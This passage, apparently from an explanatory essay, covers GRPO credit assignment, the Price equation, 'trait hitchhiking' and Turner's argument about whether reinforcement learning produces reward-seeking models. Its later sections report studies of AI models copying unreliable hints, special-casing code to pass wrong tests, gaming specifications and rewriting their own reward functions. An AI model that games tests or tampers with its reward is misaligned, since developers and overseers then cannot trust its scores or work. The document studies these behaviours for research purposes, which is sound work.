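where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $g_j$ is the gradient for token $j$. The first term is the token's own signal. The second adds up the effects of all the other tokens, each weighted by how similar its gradient is to this one's.

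Cheng and colleagues applied the two-factor form of the dot product to the network's last layer to find which pairs of tokens have similar gradients. The first factor is the similarity of the two internal states, and the second depends on the predictions. If both positions hold the same token, with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, the second factor is $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$. This is 0.64 for two occurrences of "wait" at a probability of 0.2, and 0.0001 for two at 0.99. For different tokens the factor is usually close to zero. An update on one token therefore mostly affects other occurrences of the same token, when the model was unsure of both.

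To test this, the researchers removed selected tokens from the loss, repeated the update and checked how a chosen token's probability changed. Random tokens had been raising that probability in about 50% of cases, as expected by chance. For identical tokens that the model had predicted with low confidence, the figure was about 75%. The researchers used plain gradient descent because Adam's first step keeps little more than the sign of each weight's gradient, which would have hidden the contributions of individual tokens.

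The cancellation hypothesis follows from this. A phrase that appears equally often in successes and failures gets upward and downward pushes that cancel, so training reinforces only what appears more often in successes. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the net push on any feature is the covariance between the advantage and the feature's presence. In the table, these covariances are 0.125 for filler A and 0.1875 for the right key step.

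If cancellation assigns credit, the tokens that become more likely should also be the more useful ones. Cheng and colleagues estimated a token's value by comparing 256 sampled continuations that included it with 256 sampled from just before it. Tokens that GRPO had boosted had higher values than tokens it had suppressed, in both successful and failed rollouts. An update on successes alone mostly boosted template and formatting tokens, while the full update shifted the emphasis towards content words and the conjunctions that link reasoning steps.

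The gap in value is small enough that the paper plots it in thousandths, which is about the size to expect from a single step if most tokens have almost no effect on the outcome. The gap grew with the number of prompts in the batch and the number of rollouts per prompt, as averaging would predict. It shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all rollouts succeeded or nearly all failed, because few rollouts then had signals of the opposite sign to cancel against.

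Much of this is how an unbiased gradient appears within a batch, not a separate mechanism. The hypothesis adds the role of shared weights. Two long solutions almost never reach the same position with exactly the same preceding text, so A and B can rarely be compared directly at one point. Shared weights couple updates across contexts, so "wait" on page one of a failed solution can offset "wait" on page three of a successful one. This coupling can also misplace credit, because reinforcing a "wait" that rescued one proof also raises the probability of a "wait" that only wasted space in another. The evidence for the mechanism is also less exact than the algebra, since an update to the last layer alone agreed with the full update on the direction of only about 70% of tokens.

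Cheng and colleagues tried two changes to training that should help if cancellation matters. Training software often splits a batch at random into mini-batches and updates the policy after each one, so a success and its matching failures can land in different updates. In the example, a mini-batch that held only (A, right) would push filler A by 0.375, and the corrections would arrive after the policy had changed. The first change kept all rollouts for a prompt together, and the second waited until a batch had enough of both successes and failures. With both changes, the average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 31.9% to 36.1% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.1% to 50.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model. The largest gain is the least informative, because the 7-billion-parameter model's ordinary run collapsed during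 training and anything that stabilised it would have looked good. Putting successes and failures into separate mini-batches made performance substantially worse, which is better evidence that cancellation matters.

### A process reward model inside GRPO

When several rollouts in a group open with the same tokens, those tokens are the same action in the same situation, so only the sum of their signals matters, and opposing signals cancel exactly. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO's objective is therefore identical to one that scores each shared stretch with the average score of the rollouts that pass through it. This means GRPO already contains a process reward model, which developers usually train separately.

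In the four-rollout example, two rollouts share filler A and their average score is 0.5. After subtracting the group's mean of 0.25, GRPO in effect gives filler A a signal of 0.25 in each of the two, instead of 0.75 in one and −0.25 in the other. It gives filler B −0.25. The right key step occurs only once, so it keeps its 0.75. This is a crude version of VinePPO's method, but the estimate rests on two continuations and is wrong, because the true value after either filler is 0.25.

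The proof makes two assumptions, neither of them unusual. Every token in the group must carry equal weight regardless of response length, and training must take only one step per batch, so that clipping never applies. How much text the rollouts share is harder to settle. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six, 99.8% of 6,700 groups had some shared opening, and with groups of 36 all of them did, though two responses that begin with the same word are enough to meet this test. The shared portion grew considerably as training made the responses more alike. Once a response diverges from all the others, each of its remaining tokens gets the same rollout-level signal, and only later batches and shared weights can separate the useful tokens from the rest.

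Sullivan and Koller give an example that goes against the intuition that reward strengthens what led to it. Three of six rollouts share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO makes it less likely, even though it begins the best response. They call this a flaw. In a toy task built to provoke it, GRPO found the best path early but later stopped taking it. In one configuration, GRPO never took that path in the last 50 steps, whereas a variant that divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts sharing it did so 75% of the time. On mathematics benchmarks, the variant had the higher average in three of four comparisons.

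GRPO's treatment of the opening is still defensible as credit assignment, though, because an opening that the current policy usually fails to build on lowers the policy's expected score. The credit GRPO assigns to a step depends on both the step and what the current policy tends to do next, so the signal for the same opening can change once the policy learns to follow it well.

### Checking credit against counterfactuals

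Several groups have tried to measure how much individual tokens matter, and their results give a standard for judging the uniform signal. Zhao and colleagues branched an 8-billion-parameter model's responses at chosen positions, continued each branch and recorded how much the chance of success varied with the choice of next token. In correct responses, the 10% of tokens the model was least certain about accounted for half of this variation. They then scored weighting schemes by how closely they matched these measurements, with 1 being a perfect match. Uniform weights scored 0.21 for correct responses and 0.16 for wrong ones, while their own scheme, which gives most weight to the most uncertain tokens in each response, scored 0.61 and 0.64.

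Training with that scheme, plus two stabilising measures, beat a standard GRPO variant by 7.7 to 10.5 points on three mathematics benchmarks, averaged over three runs. Its responses were longer, so it used about twice as many training tokens, but it still led when compared at equal tokens. This is consistent with the expectation argument, because a method's updates can be correct on average even if each one is mostly noise. Concentrating the signal where choices matter removes much of that noise.

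Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a control that bears on the argument more directly. They multiplied each token's signal by a random number between 0 and 1. If GRPO depended on each token getting the right signal in each rollout, scores should have fallen. Average benchmark scores barely changed: 51.1 with random weights against 51.3 without for one 7-billion-parameter model, 56.8 against 57.3 for another, and 47.8 both ways for a smaller one. The argument implies this result, because weights unrelated to the tokens don't change the direction of the average gradient.

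In a test of importance, each token in a correct solution was replaced with the model's second choice, and the model then finished the solution. A token counted as pivotal if the answer became wrong. Blanking out each token and measuring the change in the model's final answer identified pivotal tokens more reliably than the model's uncertainty did. Uncertainty is a weaker guide because a model can be uncertain between two phrasings that make no difference to the answer. Weighting the signals by the measured change raised the averages to 53.7 and 59.5 for the two larger models.

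Such tests are themselves noisy. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) warns that giving a model the same text again does not restore exactly the internal state it had while writing, though many of these experiments assume it does. Luck is a larger problem. If an agent succeeds with one search query and a rerun with a different query fails, the query may have mattered, or the rerun may have been unlucky later. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) reran search agents with the same random numbers for all the later steps, so that the two episodes differed only in the decision and its consequences. This reduced the share of decisions that got credit of the wrong sign to 6.9%, from 21.7% with independent random numbers.

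The training results suggest that relying on averaging is inefficient. Doubling the number of rollouts raised GRPO's average over seven question-answering benchmarks from 37.4% to 38.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Adding the shared-luck credit raised it to 42.7%, using 1.7 times as many tokens as the original GRPO.

### Responsibility across many evenings

In Turner's pizza story, credit assignment looks back over one evening and identifies the thoughts that led to the reward. GRPO cannot do this from a single rollout. It treats the filler and the key step in (A, right) alike, because nothing in that rollout distinguishes them. It can tell them apart only by comparison with other rollouts, in which A comes before a failure or the right step follows B. Similarly, if the diner hummed all the way to the restaurant, GRPO could separate the humming from the useful thoughts only if the diner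 also went for pizza in silence on some evenings and hummed on others when there was no pizza. A language model in training gets thousands of such comparison rollouts on the same prompt, from almost the same starting weights.

The responsibility version is true of GRPO's steps on average, but not of single rewards. Udell's argument that stray reinforcement cancels over many rewards was a plausible guess about brains, but it is close to a theorem for a language model's tokens. It also covers a case that worried Udell, a bystander that is present every time. If the model always opens with filler A, the gradient on that choice is zero, so success can't strengthen it. PPO gives a weaker guarantee when it relies on an inaccurate critic, because a filler that the critic overrates is pushed in the same direction in every rollout until the critic becomes more accurate.

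The guarantee covers tokens, but shard theory is about computations. The unit for formal tone was active when the model wrote "wait", although it had no part in the choice. If "wait" raises the chance of success by 0.1 at that point and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, then, averaged over everything the model might have sampled there, the weight from each unit to "wait" changes in proportion to the unit's activation × 0.2 × 0.1. That is +0.04 for the unit that responds to doubt about a sign (activation 2) and +0.02 for the unit for formal tone (activation 1). Averaging doesn't remove the increase for formal tone, because a stronger link from formal tone to "wait" would have produced more successes on this problem. The increase cancels only if the model is also formal in places where "wait" does harm, and a model that is formal in every solution may never produce enough such places.

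## Traits that spread because they accompany reward

In the last example, the unit for formal tone gained influence although formality did not contribute to the reward. A visible habit can strengthen in the same way. If a model's correct solutions tend to be more formal than its wrong ones, training on correctness alone can make its writing more formal.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the spread of traits that accompany reward. A trait is any measurable property of a model's responses or activations, whether or not the reward targets it. The paper compares the effect to an experiment by the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes only for tameness in 1959. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues use an equation from evolutionary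 biology to measure how far training spreads a trait in this way.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a language model, the population is all the responses the policy might write to a fixed set of prompts, and each update produces a new generation.

Give every response a trait score $s$, for instance 1 if it contains the word "hence" and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T$ is the average score. An update multiplies the probability of each response by some factor $\omega$, the new probability divided by the old one. Averaging over the new policy's responses is therefore the same as averaging over the old policy's responses and weighting each by $\omega$. If $s'$ is a response's trait score after the update, then

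$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s'] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s]\big) + \mathbb{E}[\omega (s' - s)]$$

where every average is over the old policy. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average of $\omega$ is 1. That makes the bracket a covariance, and the result is the Price equation:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]$$

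The covariance, or selection term, is positive if responses with a high trait score gained probability. The other term, transmission, is the change in the same response's trait score after an update. Transmission is zero for any trait that can be determined from the text alone, such as whether a response contains "hence", because updating the model doesn't change the text of a given response. It may be nonzero for internal traits, because the same text can activate a feature more strongly after an update than before.

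If 30% of responses contain "hence", and an update makes those responses 10% more likely on average, the selection term is $0.3 \times 1.1 - 0.3 = 0.03$ and the share rises to 33%. This calculation doesn't use reward. The equation holds for any update, even a random one, as long as the old policy gave some probability to every response the new one can produce. The equation alone can't forecast the change because $\omega$ depends on the policy after the update, which is why Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism.

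### How fast a trait grows

A forecast needs an assumption about how reward determines $\omega$. The simplest is that a small update multiplies each response's probability by $1 + \eta A$, where $A$ is the response's advantage and $\eta$ is the step size. Take a trait that is either present or absent, and let $q$ be the share of responses that have it. Write $\bar A_1$ for the average advantage of responses with the trait and $\bar A_0$ for the average without it. The overall average advantage is $q \bar A_1 + (1-q) \bar A_0$, so the selection term becomes

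$$\Delta q \;\approx\; \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(A, s) \;=\; \eta\big[q \bar A_1 - q\,(q \bar A_1 + (1-q)\bar A_0)\big] \;=\; \eta\, q(1-q)\,(\bar A_1 - \bar A_0)$$

The result is simpler in terms of the log-odds $L = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$, which are 0 when half the responses have the trait. A small change in $q$ changes $L$ by $\Delta q / (q(1-q))$, and the factors cancel:

$$\Delta L \;\approx\; \eta\,(\bar A_1 - \bar A_0)$$

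The trait's share of responses follows the replicator equation for two types, responses with the trait and responses without it. The trait's log-odds rise in proportion to its reward advantage, which is how much more reward responses get with it than without it. If each update adds 0.05 to the log-odds, a trait that starts in 1% of responses reaches 50% after about 92 updates and 99% after about 92 more. Halving the advantage only doubles the number of updates needed, so a small, steady advantage is enough to spread a trait to nearly all responses if training runs for long enough.

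Biologists use the replicator equation for populations of competing types, but it also describes learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, which shows that a simple learning rule approaches this equation as its steps get smaller.

Policy gradients only approximate the assumption behind it. Soubki and colleagues also trained a policy with a separate logit for each action. In that policy, an action's logit changes, on average, in proportion to the action's advantage times its probability. A rare action's logit barely changes even if the action does very well, because the policy seldom samples it. In a language model, shared weights make this relationship more complicated.

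Still, the equation seems to forecast real training fairly well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how much each component of Beam's reward would improve from how common the relevant behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how large its reward advantage was. It uses one learning constant, fitted on a single run and then reused. Across 318 training runs, the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. However, the reward targeted all these behaviours directly, so the result supports the growth law but doesn't test it on a trait that the reward ignores.

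### A trait with no effect on reward

Soubki and colleagues built the policy with separate logits for such a test. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Each action had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning reward. Each action also either had or lacked a trait, which was assigned once and had no effect on reward. Better actions were more likely to have the trait in some conditions and less likely in others, but the rewards were the same in all of them.

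Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when it accompanied good quality and less common when it accompanied poor quality. The important result is that its frequency changed at all. The Price equation reproduced these changes perfectly, but this fit was guaranteed because Soubki and colleagues could compute every probability exactly.

This is compatible with the zero-push result that a token that makes no difference to success gets no push on average. Each action in the table comes with a fixed trait, so the policy can't choose a good action without its trait. A language model can often leave the trait out, because "hence" is a separate token. Even so, the word can spread through solutions without any push on the word itself.

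Suppose a model solves a type of problem either by algebra or by trial and error, and that writing the word "hence" has no effect on whether it succeeds.

| Method | Share of solutions | Correct | Contain "hence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Trial and error | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Half of all solutions contain "hence". Those solutions are correct 52% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest, so the word has a large reward advantage. Suppose training raises the share of solutions that use algebra to 90% but doesn't change how often the model writes "hence" within each method. The word then appears in 74% of solutions, because the model uses it more often in algebraic solutions, which have become more common.

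This kind of growth is limited, because even if every solution used algebra, "hence" would appear in at most 80% of them. The word's reward advantage also shrinks as algebra spreads, from 24 percentage points at the start to 11 when 90% of solutions use algebra, and to zero when all of them do. Anyone who assumed a constant advantage would wrongly predict that every solution eventually contains the word.

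Shared weights can make a habit more common than that ceiling allows. If the choice of algebra and the choice of "hence" both draw on the unit for formal tone, strengthening one may strengthen the other, and the model will then write "hence" more often within algebra too. The responsibility version of shard theory can account for a word that becomes more common only because algebra does, since only the choice of algebra gained strength. A higher rate within algebra would be harder to explain, because training would have strengthened something that did not help.

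A researcher could tell the two apart by giving the trained model the first half of solutions written by the original model and checking whether it continues them with "hence" more often than the original did. The same check could be used for "wait" in DeepSeek's run, where an increase might come from a shift towards harder approaches, in which the model had always written "wait" more often.

### Copying a hint

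In their main experiment with a language model, Soubki and colleagues studied a habit with more obvious risks, agreeing with a suggested answer. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic questions with four answer options, such as $(36+22) \times 6$. Each prompt included a hint, for example that another person had suggested D. Responses could be at most 16 tokens long, which left almost no room for working. The model got a reward for choosing the correct option and none for agreeing with the hint.

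The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control group trained without hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. The researchers then tested every model on 512 questions with wrong hints. They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it than when the hint named a different wrong option. This difference is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

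Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other three conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. The total change predicted by the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Since the equation is an identity, this match mostly confirms that the sample of responses was large enough to estimate its terms.

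Soubki and colleagues say a trait hitchhikes if training spreads or suppresses it even though the reward function doesn't explicitly target it. This definition covers two different kinds of trait. A passenger is a trait that has no effect on reward, like the foxes' ears or the word "hence". A proxy is a trait that earned reward during training, even if the developers meant to reward something else.

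Copying hints was a proxy for answering correctly. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, while one that copies hints that are 75% accurate is right 75% of the time. For a small model that can't do the arithmetic without writing out the steps, copying was the best available way to earn reward. The pattern across conditions fits this explanation. Hints that are right 25% of the time are no better than guessing, so copying them shouldn't spread. At 10%, copying is worse than guessing. Avoiding the hinted option would give 30% accuracy, but the models evidently didn't learn to do so in 100 updates, since the gain over guessing is small.

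The change between 25% and 50% also suggests that the model's own arithmetic was right less than half the time. If the replicator equation describes training well, the threshold is the point where the hints become more reliable than the model's arithmetic. The model would eventually learn to follow even slightly more reliable hints, but more slowly.

The paper's opening example has a similar ambiguity. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, and Soubki and colleagues present the tail as something that accompanies fitness without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment they describe, males whose tails a researcher had lengthened mated more successfully. The tail helped the bird reproduce, whatever else it indicated, so it is a proxy too.

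Shard theory can easily explain why a model learns a proxy such as copying hints. The decision to copy a hint did raise the chance of reward, so crediting it is correct credit assignment. Udell predicted that simple learners would pick up proxies of this kind. The result is still bad for the developer, because a model that scored 75% in training gets nearly everything wrong when every hint is wrong.

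The distinction between passengers and proxies also affects what a developer can do about a trait. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an unwanted trait appears. A small penalty should be enough to discourage a pure passenger, since the model loses no reward by dropping it. A penalty on a proxy has to outweigh the reward that the proxy brings. With hints that are right 75% of the time, a penalty on every answer that matches the hint would have to exceed two-thirds of the reward for a correct answer before copying scored worse than guessing. A penalty that large would also punish a model for getting the right answer by arithmetic whenever the hint agreed. Removing the hints, or making them less reliable, removes or reduces the advantage of copying.

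### Features that grow without changing

Soubki and colleagues applied the same accounting to features inside a network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activations into many features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and followed 15 of the 32,768 features in a middle layer. Before training, five of these features were the most strongly associated with correct answers, five were the most strongly associated with wrong ones, and five had almost no association with either. A feature's trait score was its highest activation anywhere in the response.

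In one version of the experiment, training changed only the layers above the one being measured. A given text therefore produced exactly the same feature activity before and after training, so a feature's average activity could change only if the model wrote different text.

Over 20 updates, the features that accompanied correct answers still generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers became less active. The neutral features changed little. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, from 16% to 63%.

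As with "hence", these features became more active because the model wrote more of the text that activates them. Training did not change how the model computes them. A researcher who measured them only on the model's own responses before and after training could easily conclude, wrongly, that reward had strengthened a circuit. To show that a circuit was strengthened, the researcher has to feed the same text to both versions of the model.

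In the other version, Soubki and colleagues trained every layer, so that transmission could contribute too. Transmission's contribution averaged 2% of the size of the observed change for features that went with wrong answers and 55% for features that went with correct answers.

Sometimes transmission worked against selection. One feature was clearly associated with correct answers before training, yet its average activity fell over the first three updates. The model was writing more of the text that activates this feature, which on its own would have raised the average by about 0.10. But the same text now activated the feature less, which lowered the average by about 0.15. Fresh samples from all three training runs showed the same opposing effects.

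In at least one of those runs, four of the five features that had correlated with correct answers became harder to activate on the same text. The layer formula predicts that a unit becomes easier to activate if it was helping to produce rewarded text. This result doesn't contradict the formula, because Soubki and colleagues chose the features for their correlation with success, and some may have had little influence on what the model wrote. The result does count against the precedence version of shard theory, at least in the form where whatever was active before a reward becomes more likely to run.

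### Selection or reinforcement

The language of selection also appears in an older argument about what training produces. Training favours policies that score well, so, according to this argument, it will end up with a policy that tries to score well. The argument is meant to show in advance that models will come to seek reward, but whether they do is a separate, empirical question.

Turner replied in 2022 that the argument that selecting for reward produces agents that seek reward would also imply, wrongly, that people make most of their choices in order to spread their genes, since evolution selected for genes that spread. Turner also argued that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for everything that reliably goes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

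The Price equation supports this reply when the match is perfect. If two traits appear in exactly the same responses, they have the same covariance with $\omega$ whatever the update was, so selection can't favour one over the other. The reply is weaker for traits that only tend to accompany reward. Suppose the agent sometimes reaches a red object that isn't the goal. Reaching the goal then has a larger reward advantage than reaching something red, and its log-odds grow faster. In the hint experiment, selection would have favoured correct arithmetic over following hints with 75% accuracy if the model had been able to do the arithmetic. So Turner is right that selection doesn't single out the pursuit of reward, but it does favour better-rewarded behaviour over imperfect correlates wherever training includes enough cases that separate the correlates from reward and the model is capable of the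 better behaviour.

Others on the same forums hold that models don't "get" reward, since only the training algorithm receives the score. On this view, training is much like Belyaev's breeding programme, in which the foxes didn't have to want to be chosen. People who hold it may prefer "selection" to Turner's image of reward as a chisel, yet they agree with Turner that a model trained on reward need not pursue it. A person's choice of metaphor therefore doesn't reliably show whether they think models seek reward.

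In the behavioral selection model, training selects cognitive patterns, such as a circuit that makes grabbing trash more likely when trash is near. A pattern gains influence if the actions it leads to score well. *Physics of RL*, a forum post by a researcher on AI scheming, turns this into a toy model that resembles the replicator equation with some additions. Each way of thinking has its own success rate, and the model gets better at whichever one it uses more. A pattern can therefore win because it works better at the start or because the model improves at it faster. Its reward advantage depends on what the model has practised, whereas in the simple replicator equation it is fixed.

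Selection and reinforcement are hard to distinguish when training updates are small. The replicator equation follows from assuming that an update reweights responses by their advantage, and reinforcement theorists assume roughly the same. On either account, we should expect a model trained with hints that are 90% accurate to learn to copy them.

When two policies earn the same reward, comparing their scores can't predict which one a model will learn. Thinking about reinforcement suggests it will be the one the model was already closer to, since training will have strengthened that one. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to explore first. The replicator equation includes a simple version of this effect, because a trait that starts at exactly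 zero can never grow, however much reward it would have earned. Oliver Daniels, a commenter who is sceptical of shard theory's claims to novelty, thinks the interesting question it raises is how much the course of training affects the result.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Until recently, people mostly argued about such questions informally. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research contributed to the work. The Price equation adds up how much a trait spread through the reweighting of responses, while this framework is meant to identify the cause, which a developer needs to know to intervene.

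### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) found that a model cheated more after being trained only on honest solutions. Turner, who mentored the researchers, has called the experiment a win for the idea that reward reinforces earlier computations.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass it only by special-casing its program, for instance by returning the wrong value for one particular input. The researchers counted this as a hack. They instructed the model in a system prompt to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten responses per problem and used a language model to find the ones that weren't hacks. A researcher checked many of these by hand and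 removed two or three hacks that the language model had missed, which left 146 examples.

The researchers trained the model to reproduce these honest solutions, but removed the prompt's encouragement to hack. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than it had before training. When they trained it on the same solutions with the original prompt, it hacked less.

The written reasoning is the likely explanation. In half of the honest solutions the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one of them was wrong. In one solution, it considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct program. Training made the model more likely to reason this way under an ordinary prompt. This presumably led to more hacking, even though the same kind of reasoning had led to honest code in every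 example.

Among other models, the same examples made GPT-4o hack more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hack less. In every case the model hacked more than it did after training with the original prompt, so the effect probably doesn't come entirely from hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own writing.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than GRPO, which limits what it shows about reward. Training made all the tokens in every example more likely, and there were no failed examples to make any tokens less likely. GRPO would also have trained on the hacks, with a score of 0. If reasoning about the tests led to hacks more often than other reasoning did, it would have had a negative reward advantage, and GRPO with perfect labels would have made it rarer.

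GRPO also normally trains on the prompt that produced the responses. Here the responses came from a different prompt, which drew attention to the tests, so they probably contained more reasoning about tests than the model would have written under the ordinary prompt. Training on them made the model reason about tests more. This could also be why GPT-4.1 changed in the opposite direction, since a model whose reasoning already focuses heavily on passing tests has little to learn from the reasoning and more to learn from the honest programs. The researchers say their mechanism is almost certainly not why today's frontier models hack.

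Turner contrasts the reinforcement view with the idea of training as a sieve, which produces good behaviour by keeping good outcomes. The experiment is good evidence against the sieve, because every outcome used in training was good. But selection can still explain the result if it acts on how the model reasons as well as on what it finally does. Daniels also objected that people had discussed policies that score well for the wrong reasons long before 2022. Another commenter gave Turner more credit, arguing that thinking of the experiment was the hard part and that the reinforcement view had suggested it.

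One reader distinguished two claims that Turner's comment had combined. The first is that training on a correct answer reinforces the reasoning written above it, and the second is that it may also reinforce the internal computations that produced the text. The experiment is evidence for the first claim, which is what the action version of shard theory predicts for written reasoning. The reader considered the second claim less certain because the gradient favours whatever change most easily makes those tokens more likely, and that change could strengthen a different computation from the one that produced them.

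Several commenters suggested training on the programs alone, with the reasoning removed, and the researcher who ran the experiments agreed that this would be informative. If the model still hacked more after training only on code without hacks, the cause would have to be something less visible in the code rather than the intentions stated in the reasoning.

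## Whether training makes a model seek reward itself

A model that has learned to think about passing tests may still aim to write good code, or it may now aim to pass the tests. Turner's best-known claim, made in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", is that training will not produce agents that mainly want reward. The argument starts from shard theory's account of reinforcement, but it also relies on a premise that is false for language models.

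### Turner's argument of 2022

The argument has four steps:

1. A reward strengthens computations that the learner was already running when it earned the reward.
2. Early in training, the learner has no thoughts about reward, so there are none to strengthen.
3. The first motives to form are therefore about things in the task, such as trash and trash cans.
4. By the time the learner understands reward, it can also foresee that pursuing reward would replace the motives it has. It therefore avoids doing so.

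Suppose the trash-collecting agent works out that a button press changes how it makes decisions, and considers pressing the button itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press again, and before long it would stop collecting trash. An agent that wants the trash collected should therefore reject that plan. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume a learner that tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner's practical advice was to keep the button away from an agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

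Some people care a great deal about reward, and Turner expected intelligent agents to care about it too, but as a weaker, secondary value. Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. In a footnote, Turner conceded that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. That preference resembles the one in the definition, but Turner responded that pleasure and the brain's reward signal may be different things.

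### Gaming a test, tampering with it and wanting to pass it

Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a program, and tests determine its score. It could leave the bug in place and write code that returns the expected output for each test. This is specification gaming, which means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. It could also edit the file that computes the score, which is reward tampering.

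A reward-seeking model chooses actions because it expects them to score well with whatever assigns the reward. It might repair the program properly because it expects the grader to check. A model can also game a specification without seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that has simply learned to mark difficult tests as skipped.

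Since 2016, researchers have used "reward hacking" to mean both gaming and tampering. Turner thinks this double meaning led many people to believe that cheating by language models refuted the 2022 essay, and admits drafting a post that conceded the point before noticing the confusion. Specification gaming does happen. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates across 25 scenarios in a December 2026 benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and above 10% for models from several other companies. These rates don't explain why the models cheated.

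Turner's main evidence on tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of tasks it could game, ending with one where it could rewrite its own reward function. Turner reports 8 rewrites in 33,000 trials and considers this the result the essay predicted. It suggests that this model had no strong drive to tamper. It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model can usually try to earn a high score without touching the scoring code, and 2026 models are far better at finding such opportunities.

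Turner also pointed out how hard it is to identify a model's motive from its written reasoning. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, but it may also be using a loose phrase for doing well or imitating what it has read about AI.

### What pretraining does to the argument

Before its first reward, a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning, exam technique and AI systems that cheat, so the premise that early learners have no thoughts about reward fails for language models. Turner had pictured a robot that learns from button presses, and later conceded that the essay had missed this point about language models. Turner no longer endorses the argument that reward-seeking would have to arise before the learner knows about reward.

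According to the layer formula, training makes a computation easier to activate only if it helped produce the sampled tokens. A model may know what a grader is without using that idea in a geometry proof, and then rewarding the proof won't strengthen the idea. But suppose one rollout in a thousand contains the thought that the checker probably compares only the last line, and the model then takes more care over that line. If those rollouts succeed more often than others for the same problem, training will make the thought more common, so the essay's own account of reinforcement predicts reward-seeking in this case.

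The fourth step is also less secure. It requires a learner that has formed other motives first, can foresee how training will change it, and acts to prevent the change. A language model may well have other dispositions from pretraining, such as a tendency to be helpful, but it also knows about reward from the start. Its ability to resist is limited too, because a policy gradient strengthens what the model samples. The model would have to avoid writing reward-focused reasoning even where that reasoning works.

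Turner has come to consider reward optimization more likely since 2022, for three reasons. Models already know what reward is. A model may also have learned from its training text that clever AIs seek reward, and may behave that way once it sees itself as a clever AI. Finally, it seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still defends without reservation the essay's claims that reward is not by definition the optimization target and that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. These claims are about what reward is, so experiments on trained models could not easily overturn them. The essay's third claim, that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal, is empirical. Turner thinks the evidence so far supports it and has made two related predictions.

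The first prediction is that nobody will publish a credible result in which standard reinforcement learning produces a system that clearly prefers reward to the task. When the system could either get more reward without doing the task or do the task for no extra reward, it would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by deceiving whoever assigns the reward. A system would not count if developers had told it to maximise reward or trained it on demonstrations of doing so.

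The second prediction is that nobody will show such behaviour arising independently of what the model has read about AI. This prediction would fail if the first prediction failed and someone then replicated the result in a model whose training text never mentioned AI. It would also fail if the behaviour persisted after stereotypes about misbehaving AI were removed, or if a credible analysis attributed it to the dynamics of reinforcement learning alone.

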